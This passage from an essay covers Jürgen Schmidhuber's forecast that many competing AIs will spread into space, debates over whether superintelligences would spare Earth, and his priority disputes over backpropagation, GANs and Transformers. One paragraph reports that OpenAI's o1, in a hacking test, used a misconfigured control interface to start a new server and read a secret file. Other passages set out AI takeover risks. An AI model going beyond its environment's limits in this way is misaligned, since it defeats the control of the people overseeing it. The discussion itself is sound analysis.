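He expects trillions of types of AI that compete but also help each other. In July 2026 he explained altruism as a product of self-interest. If robots can solve a task only together, each has a reason to care for a sick partner. This argument applies only to useful partners, so it gives an AI no reason to look after people once they can't contribute.

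Having many AIs also makes it less likely that all of them will leave Earth alone. If 1,000 AIs each had an independent 99.9% chance of doing so, the chance that they all would is only 37%. But AIs that valued people could restrain the others, whereas a single indifferent AI would have no other AI to restrain it.

### Leaving Earth

AIs can't start in space. Plans for space industry rely on Earth for a long time, especially for electronics. In Centauri Dreams' *A Vision to Bootstrap the Solar System Economy* (2017), robots at first make simple parts locally and import their chips. They make their own chips only in stage 5, and everything they need in stage 6. Space Settlement Progress' *Autonomous conversion of asteroids into rotating space settlements* describes a similar scheme, in which Earth supplies circuits, actuators and sensors, called "vitamins", and machines build the rest.

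AIs have a practical reason to keep people alive as long as people run the factories that make those parts. That reason disappears once a robot can operate every existing machine, as Schmidhuber expects. AIs would then no longer need people, but they would still need Earth until machines could make everything in space. This is the most dangerous period in his forecast, and the vast resources of space do little to make it safer.

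### A little sunlight for Earth

Schmidhuber's figure of a "billion times more sunlight" in space is, if anything, too low. Earth intercepts sunlight over a disc of area π*r*², where *r* is Earth's radius. At Earth's distance *d* from the Sun, sunlight spreads over a sphere of area 4π*d*², so Earth's share is (*r*/2*d*)². With *r* at 6,400 kilometres and *d* at 150 million kilometres, that is about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, or 1 part in 2.2 billion.

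In 2024, Yudkowsky argued in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* that this number gives a superintelligence no reason to spare Earth. He was answering enthusiasts for rapid AI progress who expected superintelligences to leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. An AI that surrounded the Sun with collectors would lose only 1 part in 2.2 billion of the sunlight by leaving a gap for Earth, but it would still have to want to leave one. The same share of the $170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, is $77, and Arnault won't send a stranger $77 just because he can afford it.

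Yudkowsky thinks trade wouldn't save people either. Economists have shown that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything, but they assume that both go on existing. Horses could still do useful work after cars arrived, but this work was often worth less than their feed, and many were sent to glue factories. An AI might likewise get more from using Earth's sunlight itself than from trading for anything people could make with it.

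Yudkowsky argues against expecting AIs to take a few gigawatts of power and stop, because companies train them on ever harder problems, which rewards persistence. His example is o1, a 2024 OpenAI model. In a hacking test, the server it was supposed to break into failed to start. The model found a misconfigured control interface, used it to launch a new copy of the server and had that copy print the secret file. Schmidhuber doesn't rely on AIs having modest aims, since he expects them to fill the galaxy.

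Earth could still lose sunlight even if AIs move into space. *On Eating the Sun*, a forum post, points out that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light years, so it is the richest resource nearby. Mercury would be a sensible place to start collecting sunlight, which is nearly seven times as strong there as at Earth, but the collectors would orbit between Earth and the Sun.

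The best replies to Yudkowsky give AIs a reason to spare Earth. In the forum thread *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, one reader pointed to arguments by Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, that superintelligences might care about people a little. If sparing Earth means giving up a billionth of its income, an AI needs only a very weak preference to do it. Another reader changed the analogy so that you founded a company that earned $77 a year, and Arnault seized it and made it earn $170 billion. Asking him for $77 a year so that you don't starve is then much more reasonable than asking as a stranger. Others compared Earth to a national park or noted that humans are special as the species that created AI.

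That last reply is close to Schmidhuber's own. AIs that stayed interested in their origins might well preserve Earth. A reader in the thread objected that they might not care enough, since an AI might value human survival at $1 when taking Earth apart is worth far more. AIs would give up the most by sparing Earth at the start, when they have few other resources, and very little once they control the solar system. Their curiosity about people is also strongest at the start and then fades. Schmidhuber's argument works only if that interest is strong enough at first and never disappears entirely, and he hasn't shown either.

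### Whether such a future would be acceptable

Schmidhuber accepts the future he predicts, though others could believe his forecast and still dislike that future, even if people survive. "Humans are not going to play a big role there, but that's ok", he said in 2016. In the 2024 talk he compared the rise of AI to the origin of life 3.5 billion years ago and called it a privilege to witness the beginning.

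He thinks people will be content. He argues that less than a tenth of the population can do all the work needed for survival, that the rest hold "luxury jobs" that mostly involve dealing with other people, and that people will keep inventing such jobs whatever the AIs do. The notes to the January 2025 episode mention Homo ludens, "the human who plays", in this context. According to getAbstract's summary, the MLST episode also covers uploading, or copying a mind into a computer, and the conclusion that an uploaded mind would outgrow its human form.

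He explained this at more length in July 2026. Someone who had uploaded their mind, he said, might acquire a million eyes and a brain ten billion times as powerful, and would soon become "something very, very different". The expanded minds would ignore anyone who refused out of nostalgia. Even the uploads would have to compete with AIs that carry no "evolutionary ballast". He said his view had not changed since 2018, when he said people who stayed human would not be major decision-makers. He has no plan to upload himself, because he doesn't think it would make a difference.

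Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares share part of this vision. According to Mindplex's *Sorry Mr. Yudkowsky, we'll build it and everything will be fine*, a review of their book, they agree that minds from Earth, including superhuman AIs, should eventually "fill the stars with fun and wonder". But they think humanity shouldn't kill itself by rushing to do so next year. The reviewer wants to build superintelligence anyway.

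Others object to the outcome as well as the speed. One commenter on *On Eating the Sun* was baffled that people talk so casually about dismantling the Sun. The commenter argued that under any roughly democratic system, most people would probably want to keep living on Earth in their own bodies, and many would want children. A reader of *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* thought people would end up as "pets at best", even if AIs respected their property. People might have great personal freedom but would no longer influence where civilisation went. Another reader replied that being a happy pet is better than being dead.

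Schmidhuber's own timescale is a reason for patience. In the 2024 talk he estimated that AI would need a couple of tens of billions of years to spread through the whole cosmos. Taking an extra 50 years to make sure people survive the first step would lengthen that time by less than one part in 100 million.

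## The dispute with Hinton, LeCun and Bengio over who invented deep learning

Schmidhuber's complaint about credit is much older than the interviews. He says that Hinton, LeCun and Bengio failed to cite the researchers who invented the basic methods of deep learning in the 1960s and 1970s, and that they and their students republished ideas from his own laboratories. The evidence for the first claim is better than the evidence for the second.

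### The Nature survey and the earlier pioneers

In 2015 LeCun, Bengio and Hinton published a survey of deep learning in Nature. That June, Schmidhuber (2015) raised nine objections to it in *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)*. The three men had called themselves the "conspiracy". Schmidhuber complained that they "heavily cite each other" and leave out the people who started the field half a century earlier.

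Schmidhuber puts the Ukrainian mathematician Alexey Ivakhnenko first and calls him "the father of deep learning". In 1965, Ivakhnenko and Valentin Lapa published a learning algorithm for deep networks. Their method built a network layer by layer, fitting each new layer to the training data by regression, then using separate data to find and remove the units that didn't help. By 1971 Ivakhnenko had described a network with eight layers.

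Several people also worked out backpropagation long before Hinton used it. Henry Kelley and Arthur Bryson derived a continuous form in 1960 and 1961, and Stuart Dreyfus simplified the derivation in 1962. In 1970 Seppo Linnainmaa, a Finnish student, published the efficient modern version with computer code. Paul Werbos applied backpropagation to neural networks in 1982. The 1986 paper by David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams made it famous but, as Schmidhuber points out, did not cite the inventors. He adds that computers by then were 10,000 times faster per dollar than in the 1960s, which helped the 1986 experiments work.

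LeCun is best known for convolutional networks, which scan an entire image for the same small pattern. Kunihiko Fukushima had designed such a network in Japan by 1979. On an archived page from his laboratory, Schmidhuber credits Alex Waibel with combining convolutions and backpropagation in 1987, and LeCun's team with "important improvements, especially for images". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of LeCun, agrees in *The false glorification of Yann LeCun* that LeCun helped develop these networks but did not invent them and was not the first to train them with backpropagation.

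In his 2015 critique, Schmidhuber also claimed credit for his own group. The survey described how the three laureates' laboratories revived deep learning from 2006 by pre-training networks on unlabelled data. Schmidhuber replied that his "history compressor" of the early 1990s had already used such pre-training. It was a stack of networks in which the lowest learned to predict its next input and each higher one learned to compress the representation of the one below.

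He also objected to the statement that most computer-vision researchers had "largely forsaken" convolutional networks until Hinton's team won the ImageNet competition in 2012. A year earlier, his group's convolutional network had won a traffic-sign recognition contest. By his account, it was twice as good as people and three times as good as the nearest rival program, which LeCun had co-authored. The result is impressive, but it doesn't show that most researchers in the field were using convolutional networks.

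LeCun answered that it would be "pointless" to rebut the claims one by one. According to Bloomberg Businessweek's 2018 profile *This Man Is the Godfather the AI Community Wants to Forget*, he said that many people had taken his ideas too, and added, "But you don't see me complain about it." This is a weak reply, because not minding the loss of his own credit doesn't entitle LeCun to waive it for Ivakhnenko or Linnainmaa.

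### Goodfellow and the GAN

A second quarrel over generative adversarial networks (GANs) had begun the year before. *Generative Adversarial Nets*, by Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie, Bengio and colleagues, proposed training two networks against each other. A generator turns random numbers into pictures, and a discriminator estimates the probability that a picture is real.

*D*(*x*) is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a picture *x* is real, and *G*(*z*) is the picture that the generator makes from noise *z*. The discriminator is trained to maximise the average of log *D*(*x*) over real pictures plus the average of log(1 − *D*(*G*(*z*))) over generated ones, and the generator is trained to minimise this sum. If a picture is three times as common among real pictures as among generated ones, the best estimate for it is 3/(3 + 1), or 0.75. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that, with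 unlimited capacity and enough training, the generator reproduces the distribution of the real data exactly. The best estimate is then 0.5 for every picture, so the discriminator does no better than chance.

Goodfellow and his colleagues submitted the GAN paper to NIPS (now NeurIPS), the leading conference in the field. An anonymous referee, whom Goodfellow later identified as Schmidhuber, found the idea "quite interesting and appealing" but asked how it differed from predictability minimisation (PM), which Schmidhuber had published in 1992. In PM, one network turns an input into a set of features, and a second network tries to predict each feature from the others. The first network learns to make its features unpredictable, so they end up statistically independent. The reviews published by NIPS show that the referee suggested the name "inverse PM", because a GAN turns noise into realistic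 data, whereas PM turns data into something like noise.

The published GAN paper calls predictability minimisation the most relevant earlier work on competing networks and lists three differences. In a GAN, the competition is the only training criterion, while in the older method it is an extra pressure on a network that is learning something else. The older method's networks compete over a single number at a time, while a GAN's networks compete over a whole image. Finally, a GAN is a minimax game, in which one player maximises what the other minimises, and the paper says the older method is not. Schmidhuber (2019) disputes the third difference, since his encoder also maximises the function that his predictor minimises. He seems to be right, but the other two differences remain.

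The dispute became famous at the 2016 NIPS conference in Barcelona. An hour into Goodfellow's tutorial on GANs, Schmidhuber spoke from the audience for almost three minutes about his own adversarial networks and then asked for a comparison. Goodfellow answered that they had already corresponded about this, that he didn't think the old work was very similar, and that he didn't "exactly appreciate the public confrontation". Much of the audience applauded. By 2018 researchers called being interrupted this way being "Schmidhubered", and Bloomberg Businessweek reported that some young researchers hoped it would happen to them.

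Schmidhuber has since relied more on a different precursor, his curiosity design of 1990, which neither the referee's report nor the GAN paper had discussed. He argues that a GAN is a special case of this design, with the generator as the controller and the discriminator as the world model. The generator's picture is the action, and the result of that action is 1 if the picture belongs to a given set and 0 if it doesn't. If the discriminator predicts 0.3 for a generated picture, the error is 0.3, because the right answer is 0. The generator learns to increase that error, as the controller did in the 1990 design.

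The comparison is correct but omits the step that makes a GAN imitate its data. A generated photograph will almost never match one in the set pixel for pixel, so the result of the generator's actions would nearly always be 0. A discriminator that learned only from those results would soon output 0 for everything, and the generator would learn nothing about photographs. In a GAN, the discriminator also trains on real photographs, which is how the generator gets information about them. Schmidhuber published the contest between two networks first, and Goodfellow and colleagues turned it into a way of imitating a data set.

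Goodfellow's account makes influence from Schmidhuber's 1990 work seem unlikely. In *Ian Goodfellow on Inventing GANs* (Bauman, 2025), he recalls a farewell party in Montreal in 2014 where fellow students wanted to check generated pictures by comparing the statistics of every group of three pixels. Even a 1,000-pixel picture has about 166 million such groups. Goodfellow suggested letting a second network learn what to check instead. The others thought this would never train, but he went home, reused code from an earlier paper and had it working within about an hour.

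Others could reach the idea behind GANs independently. In 2010, a blogger with no connections to neural network research described training a generator against a classifier that tries to tell the generator's output from real data. He only learned of GANs in 2017. Schmidhuber himself dates GANs to "2010-2014".

Analytics India Magazine told Schmidhuber that most researchers had sided with Goodfellow. "Not the part of the community that counts!" he replied, pointing to a peer-reviewed paper of his that nobody had challenged. That paper supports the formal similarity, which is a smaller claim than that he invented GANs.

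### The Turing Award and the Honda Prize

On 27 March 2019 the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) gave Hinton, LeCun and Bengio the 2018 Turing Award. Facebook's *Turing Award presented to Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton, and Yoshua Bengio* (2019) repeats ACM's reason, which was "conceptual and engineering breakthroughs" that made deep networks a critical component of computing. ACM's announcement, reprinted by the German research centre DFKI as *Fathers of the Deep Learning Revolution Receive ACM A.M. Turing Award*, also said that the use of neural networks to recognise patterns "had been introduced in the 1980s". Ivakhnenko's work alone shows that this is wrong.

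That September, Hinton also received the Honda Prize, which the Honda Foundation (2019) said was for pioneering research in deep learning. The following April, Schmidhuber published a 6,300-word critique. Synced (2020) reported that he acknowledged Hinton's "significant contributions" but said the foundation's press release contained six "false and/or misleading attributions", including credit for inventing backpropagation.

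Hinton agreed with Schmidhuber that he had not invented backpropagation. Analytics India Magazine quotes Hinton as saying that press reports crediting him with the invention were "completely wrong" and that he would like to set the record straight. He described his main contribution as showing how backpropagation could learn distributed representations, in which a network represents each thing across many units. Schmidhuber added to his post that Hinton had resorted to ad hominem arguments and had not challenged any of the facts. They still disagree about how much credit Hinton deserves for showing what backpropagation could do, and about his failure to cite its inventors in 1986.

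Schmidhuber's 2021 technical report, *Scientific Integrity and the History of Deep Learning*, returned to the Turing Award and went point by point through ACM's reasons and the lecture the three winners published that July. In June 2022 he posted it to a mailing list and asked for corrections and missing references. Later that year, *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning* (Schmidhuber, 2022) expanded the argument into a 75-page history of the field. It opens with a sentence he often uses, that machine learning "is the science of credit assignment". Credit assignment normally means working out which weights caused an error, but he also uses the term for crediting people for their work.

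### Fast weights and the Transformer

Schmidhuber claims that he published a kind of Transformer in 1991, and the success of ChatGPT had made that claim much more important by the time of his MLST interview in June 2023. The 1991 design was the fast weight programmer, in which a slow network learns to rewrite the weights of a fast one while the fast one is running. *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) compared it with attention, the Transformer's core operation.

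A Transformer computes three lists of numbers for each piece of text. The key works like an address, the value is the content stored there, and the query says which address to look up. A fast weight programmer can use the same ingredients. It multiplies each value by its key and adds the result to a memory *W*, and later it multiplies *W* by a query to read something out:

*W* ← *W* + *v* ⊗ *k*, and then *y* = *Wq*.

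Suppose the keys are (1, 0) and (0, 1), with values 2 and 5. The memory then holds (2, 5). A query of (0.8, 0.6) returns 2 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.6 = 4.6.

Attention keeps the keys and values separate. It compares the query with each key, which gives scores of 0.8 and 0.6, and uses the scores to mix the values. If it just multiplied each value by its score and added the results, it would also return 4.6. The two calculations would then give the same answer because *V*(*K*ᵀ*q*) = (*VK*ᵀ)*q*, where only the position of the brackets differs.

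The Transformer of 2017 adds a step called softmax, which raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, so that the weights are positive and add up to 1. In this example, the weights are about 0.55 and 0.45, and the answer is about 3.35. A linear Transformer, a variant that other researchers introduced in 2020 and that needs less computation, replaces the exponential with a simpler function but still divides by the total. If that function leaves the numbers in the example unchanged, the answer is 4.6/1.4, or about 3.29.

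The division matters more when the memory fills up, for instance if the network stores the second pair twice:

| Stored in memory | Fast weights | Fast weights with division | Softmax attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pairs once | 4.6 | 3.29 | 3.35 |
| First pair once, second pair twice | 7.6 | 3.8 | 3.86 |

The division ensures that the result is an average of the stored values, here between 2 and 5, because without it the result can be larger than anything in the memory.

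The older design, the fast weight programmer, needs less computation for long texts. Softmax attention compares each new query with every key so far, which takes about 500,000 comparisons for 1,000 pieces of text and 50 million for 10,000. A fast weight programmer does one write and one read for each piece, so ten times as much text takes ten times as much work. But its memory has a fixed size, which limits how many associations it can store without interference. If each key consists of two numbers, it can store only two, because a third key has to overlap with at least one of the others.

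To fix this, Schlag and colleagues proposed that the network first look up what the memory holds for a key and then write only the correction. In the example, storing the second pair again would change nothing, because the memory already returns 5 for that key. The method helped in their tests on translation and language modelling.

Schmidhuber now calls the 1991 design an "unnormalised linear Transformer", which fairly describes its central operation. Calling it simply a Transformer is less fair, because the 1991 version had no softmax and read the memory with the input itself instead of a separately learned query.

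Jimmy Ba and colleagues, including Hinton, noticed the connection before Schmidhuber's group did. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) credits them with showing in 2016 that unnormalised attention is equivalent to the fast weight programmers of the 1990s. Hinton had therefore helped to acknowledge this piece of Schmidhuber's work seven years before the MLST interview.

### The Nobel Prize and the notes of 2025 and 2026

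In December 2023 Schmidhuber published another report on the three Turing laureates, saying in its title that they "republished key methods and ideas whose creators they failed to credit". Ten months later Hinton and the physicist John Hopfield won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks.

Schmidhuber's language became harsher in the mailing-list thread *IAIFI Research Panel* (Bradford and Juergen, 2025), where he posted as Juergen and called the award "a Nobel Prize for plagiarism". He wrote that the winners had republished methods by Ivakhnenko and by Shun-ichi Amari, a Japanese mathematician, and had created none of the important algorithms of modern AI. The case for Amari is strong because in 1972 he described a network that learns patterns and recalls them from incomplete versions, much like the one Hopfield made famous ten years later.

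Others thought the credit belonged elsewhere. Marcus argued for Werbos in *Two Nobel Prizes for AI, and Two Paths Forward*, saying that Werbos had priority on backpropagation but was bad at marketing it. As a comparison, he cited Voltaire, who spread Newton's discoveries on the Continent without acquiring any claim to them. He also quoted Steve Hanson, a long-time defender of Hinton, who agreed that the Nobel committee didn't know the history of neural networks very well. Stephen Grossberg, who has modelled neural networks since 1957, put forward his own work in *Some scientific history that I experienced relevant to the recent Nobel Prizes* and mentioned that colleagues call him the "Father of AI".

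Schmidhuber has kept claiming credit for his own group. In the February 2026 version of *Deep Learning* (2020), his account of the Munich work, he also claims credit for distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another. He calls it "key for DeepSeek", the Chinese AI company.

That June, akmaier reviewed the 1991 claims in *Five Months in Munich* and thought the new element was the support of David Ha, a co-founder of Sakana AI. Ha said that Schmidhuber's contributions had "deeply shaped my own thinking". He is in a good position to judge the influence on his own research, but he is not neutral, since he wrote the 2018 paper *World Models* with Schmidhuber, and Sakana AI made Schmidhuber its Chief Scientific Advisor in September 2026. Elon Musk went much further. According to Jazzyear, he wrote on X that "Schmidhuber invented it all".

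Critics reply that Schmidhuber now overclaims, as he accuses others of doing. They see no justification for calling his papers the root of today's models when so many people have worked on those models. Bloomberg Businessweek found many researchers who thought he overvalued theory and undervalued making things work. It also found that he was often right, and that people took him less seriously the harder he fought.

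### First publication, citation and influence

Schmidhuber told Bloomberg Businessweek that timestamps prove who did what first, and that everything else is "at best a reinvention and, in the worst case, plagiarism". If credit goes to whoever published first, the older pioneers have a clear claim. Linnainmaa was first with the modern form of backpropagation, Ivakhnenko and Lapa with working deep networks, and Fukushima with the convolutional design. Schmidhuber was first with the contest between a network that acts and one that predicts, and with a network that learns to program another's weights.

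The same rule limits Schmidhuber's own claims. Schlag and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, credit Christoph von der Malsburg (1981) and Jerome Feldman (1982) with earlier forms of fast-changing weights, and cite a 1987 paper by Hinton and David Plaut on networks with two sets of weights.

Earlier publication dates don't prove plagiarism, because the later authors may not have known about the earlier work. Schmidhuber partly concedes this. In his posting on the Nobel Prize, he says that the republication may have been unintentional at first, but that it became deliberate when later surveys still left the inventors out. He bases this on a rule from mathematics that someone who reinvents a known result must say so on finding out.

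This is his best argument against the three laureates, and it applies most clearly to the Nature survey. Hinton could plausibly have been unaware of Linnainmaa in 1986, but by 2015 the history was much easier to find, and readers expect to find it in a survey. The survey had only nine pages, but there was room for a sentence on the origin of backpropagation. The rule counts less against Goodfellow, who may have underrated the similarity of predictability minimisation but discussed it in print and explained why he thought it different.

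Judging by influence gives a different ranking. Tim Dettmers, a machine-learning researcher, changed a blog post about credit under pressure from his adviser and was ashamed of the result. He then set out his real view, that an idea, its communication and its implementation are equally important (Dettmers, 2017). On that view, Hinton earned a large share of the credit for backpropagation without inventing it, because his 1986 paper persuaded people to use it. ACM gave the Turing Award for making deep networks a critical part of computing, and the three winners contributed a great deal to that, even if ACM got the history wrong.

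The Transformer's history is awkward for Schmidhuber. Schlag and colleagues describe its attention mechanism as an extension of one that Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Bengio introduced to complement recurrent networks such as LSTM. The documented line of influence therefore runs through Bengio's laboratory, and Schmidhuber's clearest contribution to it is LSTM, for which he already gets credit. "Everybody is citing it, so it's good", he told Bloomberg Businessweek. The fast weight programmer came first, but nobody has shown that the Transformer's inventors got the idea from it.
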